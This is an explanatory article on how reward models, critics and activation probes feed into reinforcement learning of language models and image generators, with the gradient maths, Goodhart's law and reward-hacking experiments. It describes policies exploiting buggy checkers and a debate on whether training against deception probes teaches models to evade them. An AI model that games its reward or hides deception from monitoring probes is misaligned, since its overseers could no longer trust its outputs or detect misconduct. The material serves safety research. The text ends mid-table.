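# Reward predictors as training signals in reinforcement learning: gradient access and reward hacking

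## Reward predictors, policies and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and robots. Developers of language models now use it after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

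The policy is the system being trained. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and a robot's controller assigns one to every possible movement in response to a camera image. A rollout is one complete answer or episode sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is the numerical score it receives.

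Often that number comes from a second, learned model called a reward predictor, which estimates reward, correctness or some other property that developers want more or less of. Developers can connect a predictor to the policy's training in several ways, and the choice affects whether the policy gets better at the task or only at obtaining high scores.

Some tasks need no predictor because a program, called a verifier, can check the outputs. In the arithmetic game Countdown, for example, a player combines a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a short program can confirm that the equation uses each number once and gives the right total. Nobody can write a verifier for "a helpful answer" or "a good summary", and paying people to judge every rollout of a long training run would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements, train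 a predictor on them, and use it to score everything else.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which would define the intended behaviour exactly, from the proxy reward used in training. It notes that many verifiers also supply only a proxy. A mathematics checker usually ignores the intermediate steps and may misread the format of a correct answer, and unit tests run code on only some of its possible inputs.

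### Reward models, critics and probes

A reward model is a reward predictor trained on human or AI judgements of whole outputs. Suppose two answers explain how to remove a wine stain, and a rater prefers the one that warns against hot water. The developer adjusts the reward model so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and repeats this over many thousands of pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual recipe, which takes its name from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the model's probability that a rater prefers the first is

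P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first answer is about 73%. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over all the pairs, where r₁ is the score of the answer the rater chose and r₂ is the score of the other. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Other reward models learn from labels instead of comparisons. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution will prove correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

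A critic (or value function) estimates the total future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. For example, if a correct final answer to an arithmetic problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a critic's estimate of 0.7 for a half-finished solution means that about seven in ten continuations should end correctly. Developers let the policy finish its rollouts, then train the critic by regression to move its estimates towards the rewards that followed. The right estimate depends on the policy, because a strong policy will correctly complete more half-finished solutions than a weak one. Developers therefore usually keep training the critic alongside the policy, whereas a reward model typically learns from a fixed set of judgements.

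A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an output. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe on a small language model that solved Countdown problems. They recorded the activations in one middle layer at the point where the model finished its reasoning, and labelled each record by whether the answer that followed was correct. They then fitted a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the activations through σ. On problems outside its training data, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example (here a correct solution) above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

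A reward model is similar in structure to a probe. In the default design Lambert describes, a reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into a single score. That layer is itself a linear probe. Reward-model training normally adjusts the underlying network together with the linear layer, producing a separate model from the policy. Probe training leaves the network unchanged, and that network may well be the policy itself, in which case further training of the policy also changes the activations the probe depends on.

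### The training loop

Most reinforcement learning of language models repeats a cycle of sampling, scoring and updating. The policy samples several rollouts for a prompt, and a verifier or reward predictor gives each one a reward. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, such as the group's average reward, from each reward to get the rollout's advantage. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and the common ones are REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO.

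Many developers add a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each rollout is under the policy than under the reference. Training then maximises the expected reward minus a coefficient times this divergence. The coefficient can be very small. Yeung and Ramaswamy used 0.001, at which a rollout that has become ten times as likely reduces the score by roughly 0.002 points, compared with the one point awarded for a correct answer.

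The penalty keeps the policy near text similar to the predictor's training data. It measures only distance, so it penalizes good and bad answers equally if they are equally unusual.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Training a policy on a proxy reward relies on the true reward going up when the proxy does. Reward hacking occurs when this doesn't hold, and the policy scores high on the proxy reward but fails the purpose that reward stands for. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never followed the course.

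Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, and the pair is unhackable.

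Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every randomised policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a randomised policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, and some mixture will expose any disagreement between the rewards. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs exist. Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are perhaps "best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than as targets, but conceded that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. Hackability means that reward hacking is possible, not that training will lead to it. They also describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

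Failures can also come from gaps in the environment, such as a bug that lets the system skip the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates these gaps from flaws in the reward but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, a program that recognises the inputs of its unit tests and prints the expected results could go in either group.

These failures are examples of a general principle. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

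Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. If a reward model's scores contain random error, the top-scoring answer out of a thousand will owe its high score partly to that error, and its true quality will tend to fall short of its score.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A reward model trained only on short answers, where the longer ones were better, may give its highest score to a rambling five-thousand-word answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate.

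Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. If correct solutions tend to contain the phrase "let me check this", a probe may depend on it, and a policy that inserts the phrase everywhere will then raise the probe's score without solving more problems.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A seller who learns which product descriptions a shopping assistant's reward model favours can write such descriptions for poor products. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where an incentive creates the conflict, as when a bounty on dead cobras leads people to breed cobras. This arguably covers a policy trained on a predictor's score, which makes adversarial Goodhart hard to separate from causal Goodhart. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and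 questions whether Goodhart's law was ever about the regressional kind.

The classification is useful even though the boundaries between the kinds are blurred, because the remedies differ. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on the four kinds, someone who faces only the regressional kind should still pick the option with the highest score but expect less from it. Stopping short of the extreme helps against the extremal kind, and the KL penalty is one attempt to do this. The causal kind does not arise when one only chooses among existing options, such as when picking the best of several finished answers, but training changes the process that writes the answers.

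The damage from reward hacking depends on how the predictor's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. A long tail, meaning rare but very large errors, favours the strong form.

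### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a predictor on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. Those examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good result shows that the predictor works on outputs of that kind, but optimisation then changes the kind of output the policy produces.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 solutions, a predictor gives 0.9 to the 300 that are correct, 0.1 to 695 that are wrong, and 0.99 to five that are wrong in some unusual way. The predictor classifies 99.5% of the solutions correctly, but the policy that maximizes its score produces only solutions of the last kind, all of which are wrong.

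Training may not reach that policy. Shang and colleagues showed that, under policy-gradient training, the push on an output scales with both its current probability and its advantage. If each group in the example counts as a single output, the initial push towards the correct solutions is about fifty times as strong as the push towards the peculiar ones. They also proved that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training, but the starting probability required for this guarantee shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. It also assumes that the policy learns from scores alone, whereas a method that uses the predictor's gradient can move the policy towards an output without first sampling it.

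The same analysis found that some reward errors help training. Scoring a mediocre but common answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it, so the policy moves towards a better one faster. Ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model puts the better answer first, counts every mistake as equally bad. Shang and colleagues devised versions that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

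Even when no model is trained on a reward predictor's scores, selecting the highest-scoring outputs can favor ones that the predictor scores unreliably. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem in the GSM8K benchmark, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples and fell to 71.5% at 512. The paper attributes the drop to the reward model being reliable only on typical answers, while a larger pool contains more atypical ones. In support of this explanation, lowering the scores of answers that looked unfamiliar raised accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%.

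Training a policy against an accurate reward predictor can make the policy worse. Yeung and Ramaswamy used the Countdown probe's score as the only reward, starting from the same policy on whose solutions the probe had reached a held-out AUROC of 0.98. After 100 updates, the share of correct answers had fallen from 57% to 32%, while the probe's average score had risen to 0.99. The held-out AUROC gave no indication of this decline, though the experiment covered only one small model on one task.

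### What a predictor can do in training

A developer with a trained predictor can put it to work in any of the following roles:

- Differentiate through it, so that each update follows the direction that raises its score.
- Use its score as the reward for each sampled rollout.
- Multiply its score by a verifier's result, so that a wrong answer earns little whatever the predictor's score.
- Use it to discard rollouts, so that the update learns only from those that remain.
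- Use its estimate as the baseline, and take the reward itself from another source.
- Keep it out of training, and consult it only afterwards to choose or check finished outputs.

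## How a predictor's score reaches the policy's weights

Researchers often describe these roles by how much "gradient access" the policy has to the predictor, but they use the phrase loosely. Yeung and Ramaswamy apply it to a probe whose score serves as the reward, even though policy-gradient training never differentiates the probe. The phrase conflates three questions: whether training differentiates the predictor, whether the score changes the expected update, and which model's activations the predictor takes as input.

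### Three questions behind "gradient access"

A predictor is usually a neural network, so the training software can calculate how a small change in the predictor's input would change its score. Training can use this gradient or treat the score as a plain number, like a rating from a human judge.

The expected update is the average change to the policy's weights over all the rollouts the policy might sample. A reward affects this average. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled rollout changes individual updates, but these changes cancel out in the average. A probe that developers consult only after training does not affect any update.

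A reward model computes its own activations from the finished text. A probe may use the activations of the live policy or those of a frozen copy run on the text the policy wrote.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, as some common set-ups show:

| Use of the predictor | Differentiated? | Changes the expected update? | Activations it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores each answer | No | Yes | Its own |
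| Image generator learns through a reward model's gradient | Yes | Yes | Its own |
| Probe on the policy scores each answer | No | Yes | The live policy's |
| Probe on the policy enters the loss with its gradient | Yes | Yes | The live policy's |
| Probe on a frozen copy scores each answer | No | Yes | The frozen copy's |
| Critic supplies only a baseline | No | No | Its own or the policy's |
| Probe checks outputs after training | No | No | The finished policy's |

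### The two terms of the gradient

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with weights θ gives output y to some prompt, and let r_θ(y) be the predictor's score for that output. The subscript on r allows for a probe on the live policy, whose score for the same text can change when the weights do. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r_θ(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives

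∇J(θ) = Σ r_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇r_θ(y).

Nobody can sum over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns both sums into averages that training can estimate from sampled rollouts:

∇J(θ) = E[r_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ r_θ(y)].

The first term makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The second changes the weights so that the same outputs score higher.

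Standard policy-gradient methods compute only the first term. Williams (1992) introduced the original one, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, REINFORCE changes each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that weight. Williams proved that, if all weights share a constant learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

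The proof assumes that the policy's weights affect the reward only through the output. A human judge, a verifier and a separate reward model all meet this condition because they score only the output. A probe on a frozen copy of the policy also meets it, because the copy's weights never change. In all these cases ∇_θ r_θ(y) is zero, so the first term is the whole gradient.

A probe on the live policy violates the condition. REINFORCE still runs, but it omits the second term, so Williams's theorem no longer guarantees that the average update raises the expected score. RLOO, PPO and GRPO refine its update but also treat the reward as a recorded number.

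For example, suppose a policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and a live probe scores that answer 0.2. Policy-gradient training changes nothing on average, since there is no other answer to favour. Differentiating through the probe would push the weights to produce activations that score close to 1, possibly without ever changing the answer's wording.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the same two-term formula in a more general setting. It represents a calculation as a graph and traces every path from the weights to the final score. A path that passes through a random sample contributes a log-probability term, which needs only the score's value. A path of only differentiable steps contributes a derivative of the score. A reward model that scores sampled text has only the first kind of path. A live probe also has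 the second kind, which runs from the weights through the activations to the score without passing through the sampled words.

In code, the difference can come down to one line. Schulman and colleagues show how to write a function whose derivative gives the required estimate. For a live probe and a single rollout it is

L(θ) = r̂ log π_θ(y) + r_θ(y),

where r̂ is the recorded score, which the software treats as a constant. A policy-gradient method uses only the first part. Adding the second lets the gradient pass through the probe.

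### Following the predictor's slope

Gradients can also be computed through a reward model that sees only the output, provided the output varies smoothly with the policy's weights. An image generator, for example, computes pixel values from its weights and random noise, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the image. The reward model's slope then gives the resulting change in score. Schulman and colleagues call a gradient computed this way a pathwise derivative estimate, and one computed with REINFORCE a score-function estimate.

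Where both methods apply, they estimate the same gradient, but their precision can differ greatly. Suppose a generator outputs d numbers, each equal to an adjustable mean plus standard normal noise, and a predictor scores the output by their sum. Raising any mean by one raises the expected score by one, so the true gradient for each mean is 1. A pathwise estimate gives exactly 1 from a single sample.

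The score-function estimate for one mean multiplies the total score by the noise in that one number. This also averages 1, but if the means start at zero, its variance with d numbers is d + 1, because the total score includes the noise in all the other numbers. With 10,000 numbers, it would take about 10,000 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimates often grows linearly with the number of dimensions. Pathwise estimates are not always better, since they become noisy when the score changes abruptly.

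Differentiating through a predictor that reads only outputs creates no new incentive to exploit it, because the objective is the same, errors included. However, training optimizes that objective much more efficiently. The gradient at one sampled image gives how the score would change with every pixel, including changes that no rollout has tried.

Before modern reward models existed, Munro (1987) worked on learning a model of the reward and then backpropagating through it to train the network that acts. Williams described this work and also mentioned control experiments by Schmidhuber and Huber (1990), who learned the model and the behaviour at the same time.

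Text is harder to differentiate through because a language model chooses discrete tokens. Schulman and colleagues point out that score-function estimates still work for discrete outputs and discontinuous rewards, so a developer can use unit tests as a reward even though a pass or fail provides no useful gradient. A live probe is an exception among predictors used on text, because its score on any fixed text varies smoothly with the policy's weights.

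### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a question, and a separate reward model scores them. The first answer is correct. The second is wrong, but its style earns it the highest score. The third is plainly wrong.

A language model assigns each option a number called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, π_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Raising one logit makes that answer more likely and the others less likely. Differentiating log π_j with respect to z_k gives 1 − π_k if j and k are the same answer, and −π_k if they are not. Putting this into the first term of the gradient gives

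∂J/∂z_k = π_k (r_k − J).

This is the scaling with probability and advantage that Shang and colleagues described. The average score J is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.3485, which gives these gradients:

| Answer | Starting probability | Predicted reward | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.165 |
| Wrong, in the favoured style | 0.01 | 0.95 | +0.006 |
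| Plainly wrong | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.171 |

At the start, the push towards the correct answer is more than 27 times as strong as the push towards the exploit, so someone watching the first part of the run would see the policy improve.

This changes once the plainly wrong answer is less than one-sixteenth as common as the exploit. The average score then exceeds the correct answer's score of 0.9. Suppose the probabilities have reached 0.98 for the correct answer, 0.0195 for the exploit and 0.0005 for the plainly wrong answer. The gradients are now about −0.0006, +0.0010 and −0.0004, so training has begun to lower the correct answer's logit. But the exploit's gradient is about 170 times smaller than the correct answer's original gradient, so a run might well end before it has much effect.

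Some algorithms weaken this protection. The original form of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains seven correct answers with equal rewards and one exploit that scores 0.05 higher. The exploit's raw advantage is only about 0.04, but the division raises it to about 2.6. A lead of 0.5 or 0.005 would produce the same final advantage.

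### Where training ends up under a KL penalty

The gradients show where the policy starts moving, but not where it would settle. With a KL penalty, an exact calculation gives the end point. Let π₀ be the reference model, here the starting policy, and let β be the penalty's coefficient. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every answer:

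r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = constant.

Rearranging this gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β).

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three answers, the outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Correct | Wrong, in the favoured style | Plainly wrong | Average predicted reward |
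|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 83% | almost 0% | 0.94 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average predicted reward slightly, but the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 17%, well below its starting value. The exploit becomes more likely than the correct answer when exp(0.05 / β) exceeds 30, the ratio of their starting probabilities, which happens when β is below about 0.015. At 0.001, the coefficient Yeung and Ramaswamy used, the exploit would have almost all of the probability.

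These end points are the same whether training uses only the reward model's scores or differentiates through the model, because both methods have the same objective and so the same optimum. Using only scores can slow exploitation, but it does not remove the incentive.

Real training runs rarely reach the optimum, and chance in sampling can make the policy settle early. Williams discussed a simple two-action version of REINFORCE whose average update always favours the better action, but which can still settle permanently on the worse one, much as a random walk that drifts to the right can hit a barrier on the left. Settling early helps the developer if a lucky run of samples leaves the policy giving only correct answers, because it will then never sample the exploit and so never learn that the exploit scores higher.

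### Exploits have to be sampled

A score-only method can directly reinforce an output only after the policy has produced it. In the three-answer example, the exploit starts with a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout, so about 8% of groups of eight will initially contain it. Rarer exploits may never appear, even in a run that samples 512,000 outputs (1,000 updates of 512 rollouts each). If the probabilities stayed fixed, an exploit with a one-in-10,000 chance per rollout would appear about 51 times in that run, while a one-in-a-million exploit would have about a 60% chance of never appearing.

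*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows this threshold. The experimenter used GRPO to train a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic problems. The checker had a deliberate bug: it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept 55 as well as −5. The bug had no effect because the model never gave the wrong answer that the checker would have rewarded.

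The experimenter then made the exploit easier to find by including the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", along with a worked example that copied such a number. The experimenter also lengthened the problems to eight terms so that calculating the answer would fail more often. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 64% to zero and the model copied the supplied number every time.

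In another version, the checker also required at least four lines of working but did not check whether they were correct. The model could have written some plausible steps and then copied the number, but it did not learn to do this, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. According to the experimenter, the model never sampled a full fake solution, while honest solutions were common and earned the same reward.

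The experiment used one small model and a single run for each condition, and the flawed reward came from a program instead of a learned predictor. The mechanism should carry over to learned predictors, since GRPO receives only a number in both cases. But the protection depends on what the policy already tends to write, which changes during training, and a larger model may write things this one never did.

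### Does score-only access protect a probe?

Suppose a probe on the live policy detects deception, and the developer subtracts its score from the reward. Training could make the policy more honest, or it could produce a deceptive policy that the probe no longer catches. In 2026, contributors to an online forum on AI safety disagreed about whether leaving out the probe's gradient helps prevent the second outcome.

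One side argued that a probe in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations for a given text. Training favours texts that the probe does not flag, but it does not teach the policy to write the same text with different activations. They also noted that a model's internal directions can change without affecting its behaviour. In a language model, each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. If two positions in this vector are swapped, and every layer is adjusted to read and write the swapped positions, the model will produce the same text with the same probabilities, but a probe that reads one of those positions will now measure something else.

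Suppose that moving the weights in a direction v gradually rotates the activation vector without changing the text probabilities. Then ∇log π_θ(y) has no component along v for any output y, so neither does the first term of the gradient. The second term can have one, because rotating the activations changes the probe's score. Differentiating through the probe can therefore push the policy along v towards a better score, while a policy-gradient update does not. Common optimisers rescale the update separately for each weight, which may cause some movement along v, but that movement does not follow the gradient of the probe's score.

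The other side replied that reinforcement learning exists for problems where no useful gradient is available, and that it finds high-scoring behaviour anyway. If deception that the probe misses earns the highest reward, enough training may find it, with or without the probe's gradient. They also objected to treating the policy and its activations as separate, because the same network produces both and the words a model has already written affect its later activations. For example, a policy could learn to describe a cheat as a sensible engineering choice, and that description might change the probe's output when the cheat appears.

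The first argument is right about the direction of the update. In score-only training, no part of the update directly favors making a live probe misread the same text, so if the probe starts to do so, it is a side effect of other changes. The probe can still become less accurate, because most weight changes affect both the text and the activations, and representations can drift even though nothing rewards the drift directly.

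Drift can also lead to exploitation. Suppose a probe gives honest answers a reward of 0.9 and a certain kind of deceptive answer 0.1, and then drift raises the reward for the deceptive answers to 0.95. Deceptive answers now have a positive advantage whenever they appear alongside honest ones, and ordinary policy-gradient updates make them more common. A probe on a frozen copy avoids this because its score for a given text never changes. *Features as Rewards*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, scored rollouts this way. But the policy can still find new wording that the probe scores incorrectly.

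The second argument shows that the incentive remains. It is correct for a predictor that sees only the output, since both kinds of training have the same objective. For a live probe, it overstates the similarity if it means that both will reach the same weights. Differentiating through the probe can raise the score by changing only the activations, while a score-only update is not directed toward such changes. Even if reinforcement learning can find an exploit, a particular run may not sample it.

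*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes a brain-like system that stores beliefs and desires separately. A probe reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward directly updates only the desires, so Byrnes originally argued that no gradient would undermine the probe. In a footnote added in February 2026, he called this argument oversimplified. If the system already has a deceptive plan that the probe misses and tries it by chance, a policy gradient will make it repeat the plan. The system could also learn such a plan gradually, because plans that partly evade the probe earn some extra reward.

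Rarity offers less protection when a policy can reach an exploit gradually, because an exploit that is too unlikely to appear at the start may become likely after a few intermediate steps. Byrnes still thought his design was much less likely to fail than the same approach in a language model, where beliefs and desires are not separated and updates can change both. He thought the straightforward version for language models was almost certainly a very bad idea.

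How much withholding the gradient protects a probe is an empirical question. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he did not know how much harder a probe is to break without its gradients. In the discussion below his post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), one commenter guessed, without an experiment, that withholding the gradient could make things worse. The commenter reasoned that backpropagation through one probe would probably disable only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might teach the model to think in ways that other probes miss too. The two-term gradient does not rule this out. A change that defeats one probe by rotating the activations may leave a newly trained probe working well, while a change in what the model writes can affect every probe that reads the text.

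Another commenter in the same discussion compared reward models to probes and noted that developers had trained against reward models without obvious harm to interpretability. This comparison fits a probe on a frozen copy better than one on the live policy, because a policy can change a reward model's score only by writing something different. Experience with reward models is therefore weak evidence of how far a live policy's activations will drift when a probe reads them throughout training.

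## Image generators trained by differentiating through a reward model

Image generators give a training method the fullest possible access to a reward predictor, because every calculation between the policy's weights and the predictor's score can be smooth. Most current generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The process starts from an array of random numbers. At each step a neural network estimates the noise in the current array, and the sampling program uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner one. In a common version, step t computes

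x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t)) / α_t,

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂₀ + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t).

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, x̂₀ is the finished image it implies, and α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers that set the proportions of image and noise at step t. A reward model scores the finished image. Since the reward model is also a neural network, developers can use the chain rule to compute the derivative of its score with respect to the pixels and, through the denoising steps, the generator's weights. Newer generators based on flow matching predict a direction of movement instead of the noise, but developers can differentiate through them in the same way.

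Studies in this area often use the same several reward models. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates images from 1 to 10 based on the image alone, not the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on people's choices between two images made for the same prompt, and ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts.

### ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model of the same name and a training method called ReFL. ReFL runs the sampler without recording gradients and stops at a random step near the end. The network then predicts the finished image in a single step, the reward model scores this estimate x̂₀, and the gradient passes back through that step.

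*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which instead scores the finished image and carries the gradient back through all 50 steps. To avoid storing the network's activations at every step, DRaFT stores only each step's input and recomputes the activations when needed. It also uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

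A shortened gradient worked better than the full one. DRaFT-K passes the gradient back through only the last K sampling steps. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, to raise its HPSv2 score, which started at 0.270. The score reached 0.303 when the gradient passed through all 50 steps, 0.343 with the last ten, 0.350 with the last five, and 0.347 with only the last step.

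The likely reason is that backpropagating through one step multiplies the gradient by the matrix of derivatives of that step's output with respect to its input. If each matrix enlarged the gradient by 20%, fifty of them would make it about 9,000 times larger. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as K grew. Capping the gradients' size helped but did not eliminate the gap.

Truncation also makes the gradient less accurate. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes full DRaFT as an unbiased estimator and says DRaFT-K gives up this property to save memory. Beyond 30 steps, the full gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one from the last step alone. Training on the last step still changed the whole image, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues saw substantial changes only when they applied the trained weights for at least 10 to 20 steps.

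The best DRaFT variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image several times, removes it with the last denoising step, and combines the reward gradients. It scored 0.354 and learned about twice as fast as ReFL. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) proposed a similar method, AlignProp, about a week after DRaFT. In that paper's experiments, differentiating through the full denoising chain made the model collapse, so AlignProp differentiates through only a random number of steps.

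### Reaching the early steps

The early steps of denoising largely determine an image's layout, while the late steps add texture and colour. Methods that train only through the late steps therefore have trouble correcting misplaced objects. Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 address this problem.

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the chain by skipping steps. It generates an image normally, picks two random moments in the process, and connects them to the finished image with two long jumps. The reward model scores the real image, but the gradient travels back through the jumps. The part of the gradient that passes through both jumps can become very large, so LeapAlign multiplies it by 0.3. Removing that part, as the earlier method DRTune does, gave lower scores.

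Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, showed that these methods differ in which image the reward model scores, which steps carry the gradient, how much each step counts, and how much gradient passes from one step to another. The choice of image matters for reward hacking because ReFL and DRTune score an estimate that may look unlike any finished picture. When Wang and colleagues gave the reward model the actual image instead, both methods improved on all five reward models used for testing.

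*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Tencent's SRPO, which trains the early denoising steps in a different way. SRPO adds known noise to a finished image, and the network removes a small part of it. Because the added noise is known, SRPO can subtract the rest without running the network again. The gradient therefore passes through only a short calculation, even at a very noisy step.

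SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a desired description such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one such as "CG render". In the models it uses, the score is roughly a product of an image vector f(x) and a text vector c, so the difference is

r(x) = f(x) · (c₁ − c₂).

If the reward model gives reddish images an extra 0.05 regardless of the description, this bonus cancels out in the difference. A bias that depends on the description would remain.

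### Comparison with score-only training

DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trains the same kind of generator without the reward model's gradient. It treats each denoising step as an action. The sampler adds a little random noise at every step, so each new array is a draw from a distribution with a known density, and REINFORCE applies:

∇J = E[r(x₀) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)].

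A single number, the score of the finished image, adjusts the probabilities of all the steps that led to it, so many images are needed to tell the useful steps from the irrelevant ones.

Clark and colleagues reported that their approach raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach an average of 7.4. They got the DDPO figures from its developers because the published results came from code with a bug.

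Shen and colleagues compared newer methods on FLUX.1-dev, a larger open generator. All of them used HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, as the reward model. DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators, was the only method that used just the reward model's scores, not its gradients. Direct-Align is SRPO without the relative reward. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, and the table gives the share of images they rated "excellent" overall. GenEval is a separate test that uses rules to check whether an image has the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions.

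| Method | Reward model differentiated? | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Rated "excellent" | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.289 | 0.678 | 5.3% | – |
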